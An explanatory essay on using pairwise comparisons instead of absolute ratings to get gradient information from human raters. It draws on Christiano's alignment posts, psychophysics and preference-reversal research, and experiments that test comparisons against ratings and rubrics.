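# Pairwise Comparison as a Source of Gradients from Human Raters

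## Improving something when only a person can say what is better

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and says which is better. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious a crime seems. Engineers also use it to tune systems whose quality depends on what people think of them. An engineer makes two slightly different versions of a system, asks a person which is more acceptable, and repeats this with many other small changes. Together, the answers indicate which way to adjust the system.

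The method is useful when a system has adjustable settings, called parameters, and a person, called the rater, judges whether one choice of parameters is better than another. Because quality depends on the rater's judgment, nobody has a formula for it that they could apply calculus to. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives the examples of a person comparing two search engines by their results for the same query, or two language models by their responses to the same prompt. Language models can also act as raters, at much lower cost than people.

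Engineers sometimes write a formula anyway. In *Learning from human preferences*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, Amodei, Christiano and Ray describe trying to get a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Their hand-written formula multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that grew mainly with the robot's height. The robot trained on it did flip, but they called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip they got from human feedback. This is a single demonstration, and they judged the elegance themselves. Still, most people can recognize a good backflip but would struggle to write a formula for one.

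### What a gradient is, and how small changes reveal it

A viewer can adjust a picture on a screen with two sliders, brightness and contrast, both set to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Let x be the current pair of settings and v(x) be how good the picture is to the viewer, where higher values are better. Suppose a meter could measure v directly and showed 62.0 at these settings. Raising the brightness by one notch changes the reading to 62.6. Returning the brightness to 50 and raising the contrast by one notch instead gives 61.2.

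Those readings give slopes of 0.6 per notch of brightness and −0.8 per notch of contrast. Together, the slopes form the gradient of v at x, (0.6, −0.8). For small moves, changing brightness by s and contrast by t changes v by about 0.6s − 0.8t. The gradient also points in the direction of steepest improvement, here 3 notches more brightness for every 4 notches less contrast. A move of (+3, −4) gains about 5 points, while moving the same distance in brightness alone, (+5, 0), gains about 3. The slopes change as the settings change, so the engineer takes a modest step, measures again and takes another.

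A small trial change of this kind is called a perturbation. It has a direction u and a size h, and it turns x into x + hu. Applying it both ways gives a mirrored pair, x + hu and x − hu, and the difference between their values divided by 2h estimates the slope along u. With two sliders, it is easy to test each one separately. Doing the same for a million parameters would take at least a million trials, so practitioners often change all the parameters at once in a random direction and average the results over many such directions. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of estimating gradients from such differences back to the 1950s. "Zeroth-order" means that the procedure uses only the function's values, not its derivatives.

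Without the meter, the engineer could ask the viewer for an absolute rating, which is a score for one item on a scale, given without comparing it to a second item. Suppose the viewer's scores are right on average but vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, which would be good for most people. The engineer wants to detect a difference of 0.6 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7. The viewer would then give the better picture the lower score about 47 times in 100. For one slider at one setting, the engineer would need to average more than 550 pairs of scores to reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, half the difference they want to detect.

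Changing the brightness by ten notches instead of one would cut the scatter in the estimated slope tenfold, because the engineer divides the same error by a larger h. But ten notches may be enough to wash out the highlights, and the average slope over that distance may not match the slope at the start. Liu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for measured values in general. The estimate gets closer to the true gradient as the perturbation shrinks, until noise outweighs the difference between the measurements. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* proves that some gap between optimizing from noisy values and optimizing from noisy gradients is unavoidable.

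### The comparison loop

Pairwise comparison keeps most of the procedure but changes the viewer's task. The program still perturbs the picture, but it shows the viewer both versions and asks only which is more acceptable. It records the answer as C(a, b), which is +1 if the viewer judges the first version, a, to be better and −1 if the viewer prefers the second, b.

Suppose a round starts with the brightness and contrast sliders both at 50. The program picks a direction, such as (+3, +4), and makes a mirrored pair of pictures, one at brightness 53 and contrast 54 and the other at 47 and 46. The viewer prefers the second, so the program records −1, a vote for lowering brightness by 3 notches and contrast by 4. It then tries another direction, with one picture at 54 and 47 and the other at 46 and 53. The viewer picks the first, a vote for (+4, −3). The next pair differs only in brightness,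 and the viewer prefers the brighter picture, a vote for (+5, 0). The last pair differs only in contrast, and the viewer prefers the lower-contrast picture, a vote for (0, −5).

The average of the four votes is (+1.5, −3), so the program moves the picture to brightness 51.5 and contrast 47 and begins again from there.

The imaginary meter gave a direction of 3 notches of brightness for every 4 of contrast, and the votes gave 2 for every 4. That is a decent approximation from four answers that contained no numbers, though the example is favorable because the viewer made no mistakes. The votes also don't record how much better one picture was than the other. If the slopes hold over these distances, the pictures in the first pair differed in value by 2.8 points and those in the second by 9.6, yet each pair produced one vote of the same size. Whether many such votes can make up for this loss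 depends on the pattern of the rater's mistakes.

*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) develops such a loop. The program perturbs the current point in a random direction, with every direction equally likely, and receives only the result of a comparison, which may be wrong. In numerical tests, the algorithm successfully optimized mathematical functions that were themselves subject to chance. The paper presents putting a person in the loop as a future application.

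### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the backflip, had already argued for comparisons in a short post called *Optimizing with comparisons*. The post is part of the literature on AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. It appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, probably around the start of 2016 or a little earlier, since Christiano last edited the blog's index on 2 February 2016.

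In the post, an AI system chooses an action a, and a person must say how much they approve of it. Christiano imagined doing that job, and saying which of two actions is better felt much easier than the obvious method, which is to give an action a rating V(a) between 0 and 1. Christiano thought rating would be "really hard" because how good an action seems depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done, and Christiano often had no absolute sense of how good an option was in isolation.

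So Christiano replaced V(a) with a function C(a, a′) that takes two actions and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the first action is better, and a larger one means it is better by more. Swapping the actions should flip the sign, so that C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Real people may break that rule. Chen and colleagues observe that someone comparing two very similar designs may respond according to which they saw first. This can be corrected by asking in both orders, subtracting the second answer from the first and halving the result. Christiano also suggested that reviewers might find it easiest to give only +1 or −1, perhaps with 0 for a tie. The picture example uses the ±1 version.

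Christiano noted that comparisons can be used to evaluate a proposed perturbation of a model or to choose among several candidate models, and thought that most optimization methods need nothing more. The post also gives a rule for training on comparisons between a model's own outputs, and discusses where that training ends up if the rater's preferences are circular. Christiano considered the most important application to be training a second model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using its predictions to train the first. The second model is a preference predictor, often called a reward model.

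The post's only evidence that comparing is easier than rating is Christiano's own sense of what rating would be like. His report is plausible, and many people who have marked essays would recognize it. But comparing could feel easier without being more accurate, and the post has no data on ease or accuracy.

### Two older lines of work

Neither half of the idea was new. The psychological half goes back at least to 1927, when Louis Leon Thurstone published a method for placing items on a scale using only the proportion of judgments that favored one item over another. If 90% of judges call one offense worse than a second and 55% call it worse than a third, the second is presumably further from the first on the scale than the third is. Thurstone's model assumes that an unobserved quantity, the latent value, lies behind each answer. For the picture, that quantity is v(x). Chen and colleagues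 still use Thurstone's model as a standard example of a rater who is close to guessing when two items are nearly equal and more reliable when they are far apart.

The other half comes from engineers and mathematicians who needed to optimize things without derivatives. Some of their best-known methods, called direct search, use only which of two measurements is better, not the size of either. The method of Robert Hooke and T. A. Jeeves tries a step up and a step down on each parameter in turn and keeps whatever helps. The method of John Nelder and Roger Mead, applied to two sliders, keeps three settings, drops the worst and usually tries a new one on the far side of the other two. Both methods date from the 1960s and would work in principle with a person in place of the instrument, though neither estimates the gradient. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* later presented an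 algorithm that needs only yes-or-no comparisons and proved it nearly optimal when the value function has a single peak that curves away on every side.

### What has to be true for the method to work

The case for the comparison loop combines three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

One assumption is that people's comparisons are more reliable than their ratings. Chen and colleagues take this as given for many applications, using the example that choosing the better-looking of two designs is easier than scoring both. Only experiments can settle whether the assumption is true. If a viewer compares two pictures by mentally scoring each one and reporting which score is higher, with the same independent errors as in ratings, the comparison has all the noise of the ratings but lacks the scores. Comparing helps only if seeing the two versions together removes some of the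 error.

Another claim, this one mathematical, is that comparisons contain enough information to find a gradient. They can't reveal its length if the rater never makes mistakes. Suppose a second viewer cares about the picture exactly twice as much as the first, so that every value doubles. If neither makes mistakes, they answer every question identically, even though one has a gradient twice as long as the other. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) shows more generally that an algorithm learning only from comparisons will follow the same path for any two value functions that produce the same answers. Comparisons can still reveal the gradient's direction, which is what the engineer needs to know which way to move the sliders. A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that the mistakes become more common as the two versions get closer in value. Chen and colleagues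 prove that answers from such a rater determine the gradient up to a fixed positive multiple.

Even when the comparisons are reliable and the estimated gradient is accurate, following the gradient can lead to a bad result. A viewer might prefer the slightly brighter picture in every quick side-by-side test and end up with a screen that is tiring to watch for a whole film. A preference between two pictures seen for a few seconds can be a poor guide to what the viewer wants from the screen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader objection, disputing the assumption, which it argues is dominant in AI alignment practice, that preferences adequately represent human values. If that objection is right, collecting more comparisons will not fix the problem, because they only make the estimate of the rater's preferences more precise.

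## Why comparing is argued to be easier than rating

A viewer who rates a picture 62 out of 100 needs some idea of what 62 means and has to apply the same idea to the next picture. People who favor comparisons doubt that raters can do this. They also argue that showing two items together removes errors that remain when items are rated separately, and some psychologists add that humans are generally better suited to relative judgments. The evidence for these arguments is very uneven.

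### Do raters have a stable scale?

Psychologists have studied judgments of single items with a task called absolute identification. The experimenter picks a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of increasing loudness, and numbers them in order. The participant hears one tone at a time and gives its number. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of these experiments. It starts from George Miller's 1956 observation that people do surprisingly badly at the task, considering how well they can tell the same items apart in pairs.

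Researchers measure performance in bits. Someone who identifies two equally likely items without error transmits one bit per answer. With four items it is two bits, and with eight it is three. As the experimenter adds items, the number of bits soon levels off, whereas it would keep rising if people had a fine internal scale. For pitch, the limit was 2.3 bits in two studies, which is equivalent to identifying about five items perfectly, and 1.6 in a third. For saltiness it was 1.7, and for the strength of a smell 1.5. Some visual judgments have higher limits, up to 4.5 bits for the angle of a line in one study, but most of the limits that Stewart and colleagues list are between 1.5 and 3.5.

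The participants could perceive the differences between items, but they had trouble keeping track of where each item belonged among many. In one experiment in the review, the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz in the narrowest condition and from 363 to 652 in the widest, and the extra spacing made almost no difference to accuracy. In another, participants could tell two neighboring items apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but their accuracy on the same items dropped considerably when the set was larger.

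Listeners' answers also depended on what they had just heard. People tend to judge a loud tone as quieter than it is when it follows a quiet one, so their answer shifts towards the previous tone. Tones from further back have a weaker, opposite effect. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this sort. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, extend the point to surveys and evaluation forms. They conclude that people cannot use an absolute scale and rely on reference points from recent experience.

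Raters can also start from different reference points. *When good = better than average* gives the example that a woman who is 5 feet 9 inches tall is more likely to describe herself as tall than a man of the same height. In the five experiments of *How are personality judgments made?*, participants rated the same person's personality differently depending on how that person's behavior ranked within a group. Two managers with different groups in mind could therefore give the same employee different scores even if they agree on what the employee did.

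A single rating in the laboratory carried about two bits of information, while the answer to "which is better?" carries at most one. But a rating locates an item only roughly within the whole range. The two pictures in the comparison loop are almost the same, so a viewer with about five usable categories would usually give both the same rating.

An engineer can also give raters some of the scale they lack by telling them what the worst and best cases look like. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a college applicant from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score that she had supposedly earned on an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating was 5.2 for a score of 1,200 and 5.5 for a score of 1,300. Among students who were told that the worst score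 was 1,100 and the best 1,400, the averages were 4.0 and 6.5, a difference several times as large. Raters are harder to inform in this way about a system still under development, because nobody knows what the best possible version would be like.

The influence of recent items may be correctable too. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* (Mozer, Link and Pashler, 2011) uses a statistical procedure to recover people's impressions from their ratings without knowing the right answers, and reports significant improvements. Comparisons have a similar problem, since Stewart and colleagues cite evidence that judgments of relative intensity are pulled towards the preceding item.

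Psychologists still disagree about why people do so badly at absolute identification. Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. In their account, participants judge how the current item differs from the previous one and combine that with the experimenter's feedback on the previous answer. If so, a rating is itself a comparison with a remembered item. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents evidence against this account from two experiments. Other critics found that people become more accurate after a large jump between items, and argued that the theory could predict this only by getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the theory does predict the improvement but underestimates its size.

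The limit and the drift are solid findings whichever side is right, but the claim that people have no absolute scale at all is less certain. Judging a design also differs somewhat from naming a tone by number, because the rater may have years of relevant experience. Practice helps surprisingly little with tones, but it may help more with some other kinds of judgment.

### Sensitive and consistent at the same time

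Christiano argued that training an AI system on scores between 0 and 1 places two conflicting demands on the rater. Every pair of importantly different options needs clearly different scores. The rater therefore has to be sensitive to slight differences, because a system that earns the same score for a slightly better output has no incentive to produce it. The rater also has to be extremely consistent, because the system will treat a score from today and a score from last week as if they were in the same units.

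A viewer who rates two versions of a picture on a scale from 1 to 5 can probably repeat their own scores, but they will give both versions a 3. On a scale from 1 to 100, they can express the difference, but a picture they give 62 today may get 66 tomorrow.

People can be extremely insensitive to quantity when they see only one item. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey that asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group was told 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

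Training makes it harder for a rater to separate outputs while keeping the scale consistent. At the start, nearly all of a system's outputs are bad, and a rater who saves the upper part of the scale for good ones has to fit nearly all the scores into the bottom. Later, the scores crowd together near the top. The rater can stretch the scale each time to separate them, but then old and new scores no longer mean the same thing. With comparisons, the rater never has to make this choice, because a vote between two pictures today does not need to use the same scale as a vote between two other pictures last week.

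Scores only have to be consistent on average, since the engineer can collect many of them. But the slider example needed more than 550 pairs of scores to estimate a single slope, and Christiano argued that direct comparisons would avoid some of this noise. Comparisons aren't perfectly consistent either, since a viewer who sees the same two nearly identical pictures twice may well choose differently the second time.

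Christiano also considered ways to make ratings work. An evaluator with unlimited time could list everything the system might have done before scoring what it did. Christiano considered this fine in principle but useless for real evaluators. Alternatively, a critic could propose a different action, and the rater could adjust the score according to how good that action was. But the rater would then have to consider a second action, and Christiano described direct comparison as a simpler and cleaner version of the same scheme.

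### Errors that cancel

The most precise argument for comparisons concerns errors that affect both items equally. In another post, *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Christiano imagines Alice and Bob choosing between two projects that reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much the first project would cut emissions and multiplies this by how much good she thinks each unit of reduction does. Bob does the same for the second project. They pick the project with the higher total.

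Suppose the first project cuts 110 tons and the second 100, and Alice and Bob both get these figures right. Alice values a ton at 40 and Bob values it at 50. Her total for the first project is 4,400 and his for the second is 5,000, so they pick the worse project. Neither of them was biased, but they guessed separately at a value that was the same for both projects, and their guesses differed by more than the projects did. If they had compared the tons directly, they would not have had to estimate what a ton is worth.

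A single rater's scores can also shift from one day to another. Suppose picture A is 0.5 points better than picture B. The rater's mood and the light in the room raise or lower all of a day's scores by the same amount, which varies between days with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each score also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Both the daily shift and the separate errors are normally distributed.

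If the viewer scores A on one day and B on another, the error in each score has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. The error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 1.48. The true gap of 0.5 is about a third of that, so A gets the higher score about 63% of the time.

If the viewer sees the pictures side by side, the day's mood and lighting shift both impressions equally and cancel out. Only the separate errors remain, with a combined standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42. The gap is now larger than the typical error, so the viewer picks A about 88% of the time. To match that accuracy with scores from separate days, the engineer would have to average about twelve days' scores for each picture.

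Comparison does better in this example because the shared error is large. Without a shared error, the viewer would get the order right 88% of the time by either method. So the argument needs evidence that a real rater's errors change between occasions and affect both items alike on any one occasion. Christiano reported getting different results when he estimated the same thing several times without remembering his earlier estimates. He suspected that everyone does, but had not seen research on it. A reader of the post pointed to an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people a trivia question and then asked it again three weeks later. Averaging one person's two answers gave a third of the improvement that averaging two people's answers did. It would have given none if people's errors never changed, so the experiment is evidence that errors change between occasions, but it does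 not show that two judgments made at the same moment share an error.

### Seeing both items, or not using numbers?

A good reply to the cancellation argument is that the benefit comes from judging the two pictures together, which the viewer can also do with numbers. If they look at both pictures together and write down 6.1 and 5.7, the day's mood has affected both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The order would again be right 88% of the time, and the engineer would also have an estimate of the size of the gap, which a comparison does not record.

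Limiting the viewer to whole-number scores, however, loses some information. In the same example, the two pictures would tie just under half the time, be in the right order half the time, and be in the wrong order the remaining 2 or 3% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin flip would give the right order about 74% of the time, compared with 88% for a direct choice. A finer scale would recover most of this loss if the viewer could make such fine distinctions.

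Hsee and colleagues also distinguish how people see the options, together or alone, from how they answer, such as with a choice, a rating or a price. Many experiments change both at once. In one, participants considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When they saw the options in pairs, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the options one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. The difference could come from the pairing, the rating scale or both.

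People's preferences depend on both whether they see options side by side and what kind of answer they give. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked everyone to name a price and varied only whether they saw the options together or separately. Their preferences still reversed. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), whose work Hsee and colleagues discuss, showed everyone several products together and varied the kind of answer. Participants who had to choose one product favored cheaper ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favored more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

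Judgments still depend on context when raters don't give numbers. *How are personality judgments made?* found the same pattern in its personality experiments whether people used a seven-point scale, allocated 990 points, or chose between two answers. None of these studies shows that one format is more accurate, because that would require an experiment with an independent measure of the right answer.

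### Comparison and social life

Goffin and Olson (2011) argue in *Is It All Relative?* that people may judge themselves and others more accurately through comparisons with other people. They cover job performance, attitudes and personality traits, and offer an explanation based on evolution and on how people think about one another. If humans are generally better at relative judgments, that is a reason to expect comparisons to work well.

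Goffin and Olson's comparative ratings, however, differ from pairwise comparisons because they can still be numbers. *When good = better than average* describes a scale on which people scored the attractiveness of a person in a photograph relative to an average student, with −3 as the lowest score and +3 as the highest. Someone using that scale has a reference point but looks at one photograph at a time. Evidence for such scales therefore supports giving raters a reference point, but does little to settle whether to drop numbers.

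The explanation has had little testing. For a 2019 conference poster, *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, Carver, Goffin and Factor asked people how they rated their own work. For relative ratings, people first evaluated their performance and then compared it with a reference group. For absolute ratings, they took a single step and considered less. The poster suggests that this difference may help explain the advantages of relative ratings. But it seems at odds with the idea that comparing comes more naturally, because people evaluated first and then did extra work to compare. They may have been more careful with relative ratings simply because the task made them think longer. People's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable, and they can't be used to test a claim about evolution.

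Research on relative formats is scarce. *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance* (Jelley, 2016) cites an estimate that they feature in less than 4% of published research on performance ratings. Even a well-tested account of how people judge colleagues might not apply to how they judge pictures or search results. This argument adds less to the case for the comparison loop than the other arguments for comparison do.

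### Two items that are good in different ways

These arguments are most plausible when the two items differ in only one respect. It is less clear whether comparing is still easier than rating when each item is better in a different way.

Cancellation is weaker when the things being compared are less alike. If Alice's project reduces emissions and Bob's improves health, they can no longer ignore the value of a ton. Christiano answered that such projects still share some uncertainties, for example about social conditions in the countries where they operate, and that careful analogies could remove part of the error. But partly shared errors help much less than fully shared ones. In the picture example, the day's shift was identical for both pictures, and the side-by-side judgment was right 88% of the time. If the two shifts had a correlation of 0.9, it would be right 79% of the time. With a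 correlation of 0.5, it would be right 68% of the time, not much better than the 63% for ratings on separate days. Mirrored pairs are less affected because two slightly different versions of one system have nearly everything in common.

Seeing the items together can also change what people care about. Hsee asked students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, the average offer was higher for the one in good condition, although that difference was not statistically clear on its own. Hsee's explanation is that everyone knows a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one to compare it with.

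The same thing happened with two candidates for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the experienced candidate more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. On a scale from 1 to 4, students rated their understanding of the grades 3.7 and their understanding of the programming experience 2.1.

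In a further experiment, Hsee tested the explanation by telling only some participants the range of sound distortion among CD players on the market. One player in the experiment held 5 discs and had less distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had more. The table gives the average prices participants were willing to pay.

| What participants saw | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
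|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, range given | $222 | $186 |
| One player, range given | $222 | $177 |

The preferred player depended on whether people saw one or both, but only when they weren't given the range. This is good evidence for Hsee's explanation, and shows that information about the scale can sometimes substitute for a second item.

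These reversals are a problem for the view that ratings are noisy versions of comparisons. The cancellation argument assumes that the same latent value produces both ratings and comparisons and that only the errors differ. But random error would not make one player's average price higher than the other's when people see both players and lower when they see only one. People weigh the same qualities differently in the two situations, so ratings and comparisons can have different gradients.

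People sometimes make clearly better judgments when they compare options side by side than when they judge each one alone. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one set of dinnerware at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The larger set is at least as good, since the broken pieces can be thrown away.

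In other cases the comparison may mislead. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper choosing between two loudspeakers at the same price, an attractive one and an ugly one that sounds slightly better. In the shop, the shopper can hear the difference and may buy the ugly one. At home, without a second speaker for comparison, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still sees the ugliness. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments do not establish whether either way of judging is reliable.

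Hsee and colleagues think that seeing the options together is better in most cases, especially for finding the one that is objectively most valuable. They think judging each option separately may work better if people will use the chosen one by itself. Most people who use a search engine see one set of results at a time, so an engineer who tunes it with side-by-side comparisons may be giving weight to differences its users would never notice.

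## Experiments that set ratings against comparisons

Researchers use different measures to test whether comparing works better than rating. Some check whether two viewers who see the same pair of pictures prefer the same one. Others show one viewer the same pair twice and check whether the answer changes. If the researchers know which picture is better, they can count how often viewers choose it. Researchers can also time the answers.

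A format can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Viewers who always picked the brighter picture would agree with each other, repeat their own answers and decide quickly, but they would be wrong whenever the darker picture was better. Two viewers with different tastes could each be consistent and still disagree. For tuning a system, accuracy matters most, and speed comes next because faster raters give more answers in the same time. But few questions of taste have a known right answer, so studies of taste mostly measure agreement.

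### Getting a known order right

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. In one experiment, people either estimated the distances between American cities or said which of two distances was longer.

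Five of the tasks had right answers. To score both versions the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. The other two tasks, judging advertising taglines and how relevant images were to a search for "Internet", had no right answers, so their error is how often participants disagreed with each other. The times are medians for a whole task.

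| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, numbers | Time, comparisons | Time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
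| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by silently estimating a number for each, since the two formats would then have had about the same error. Ties between rounded numbers may explain part of the gap. The advantage varied widely across tasks. When people typed in distances, their numbers put the distances in the right order barely more often than chance. For taglines, one of the tasks most like judging a design, the errors of the two formats differed by only two points.

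Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *JudgmentBench*, where 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers set an intended ranking by instructing Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each one. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each of them with a rubric, a checklist of up to 26 criteria that add or deduct points.

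For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments into one ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended ranking, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The two methods differed much less on individual judgments. Comparisons favored the better answer 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time.

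Pooling made this modest difference much larger. The lawyers made an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. Because there are only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbors also cuts a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The comparison loop collects one answer per pair, so the 66.9% is a better guide to what an engineer would get from it.

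The lawyers may also have been responding to length. In 99.3% of the pairs, the better answer was longer. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer won 70.3% of these pairs the first time and 43.7% the second. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing, and the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal lengths. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have raised the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may also be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more.

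A detailed rubric is also very different from a simple rating. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers at different levels earned on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most of the checklist did little to separate the answers. A lawyer who gave each answer one overall score out of 10 might have done much better, but the experiment didn't test this. Its results are good evidence that comparisons beat these rubrics, but much weaker evidence that they beat ratings in general.

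### When less noise makes up for less information

Even if comparisons are right more often, they do not record how far apart the items are. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower error makes up for this. In their model, a rating is an item's true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison adds a random error with standard deviation σ_o to the true difference between two items and records only the sign of the result, as in Thurstone's model.

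Suppose raters give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items for ratings or over all the pairs for comparisons. With ratings, the average squared error in the estimated values is σ_c² × d/n. With comparisons, the worst-case error of the best possible method lies between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n, where κ is p(1 − p) and p is the chance that a rater gets the most widely separated pair right. As p approaches 1, κ approaches 0 and the upper limit grows, because a rater who always gives the same answer about a pair reveals nothing about how far apart the two items are.

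Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so the choice of format depends on the error in a single answer and how spread out the items are, not on the number of items or answers. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the same for a wider family of models of how raters answer in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

The bounds are too loose to give an exact threshold, though. Since κ is never more than 1/4, they can guarantee a win for comparisons only when σ_c is at least nine times σ_o, and a win for ratings only when σ_o is at least 70 times σ_c. Most real cases probably fall in between.

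Under Thurstone's model, about 1.57 comparisons (π/2) of two nearly equal items give as much information about the gap between them as one numerical estimate of it with the same error. Comparisons are therefore the better choice if the standard deviation of their error is less than about 80% of the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two scores. In the earlier example of a viewer whose mood and lighting changed from day to day, the two standard deviations were 0.42 and 1.48. The comparison's error was 28% as large, so comparisons are clearly the better choice. If that viewer instead scored both pictures side by side on a fine scale, the two errors would be equal and scores would be the better choice.

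Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot study in which the engineer asks a few questions with known answers in both formats, estimates the error in each, and then chooses a format. They checked this advice against three of their own tasks by repeatedly drawing five participants from each version and estimating the true values from their answers. For distances, where comparisons had been far more accurate, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numerical answers. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51, and for spelling mistakes, where both formats had been poor, it was 0.36 and 0.35. The differences for piano notes and spelling mistakes were small compared with the variation between panels of five. Comparisons produced the more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

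### Agreement between raters

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people make both simple ratings and pairwise comparisons. They divided 15 experts on Chinese painting into three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on composition, brushwork, color, artistic conception and overall quality. They could look at reference paintings for each score at any time, which gave them some of the scale that raters usually lack. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

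Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured how closely the five rankings on a panel matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of panel and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

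These figures favor comparisons because the experts did far more comparing than rating. Each panel compared 612 pairs. An expert rated each painting once on each quality but judged it in about 24 comparisons, so individual mistakes could average out. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned the ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement one pair at a time. On this measure, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, comparisons scored 0.373 and ratings 0.306. Comparisons still did better on this fairer test, though ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties and the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them.

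Another check varied the number of experts. Rankings from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. For ratings, the average correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. The whole panel spent about 7 hours rating and about 108 hours comparing, so three experts together needed roughly an hour and a half to rate the paintings, compared with about seven hours for one expert to compare them. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because each format was measured against its own full-panel ranking and three experts are a larger share of the panel than one. Still, they give little reason to think that comparisons are a better use of experts' time than ratings when ranking 50 paintings.

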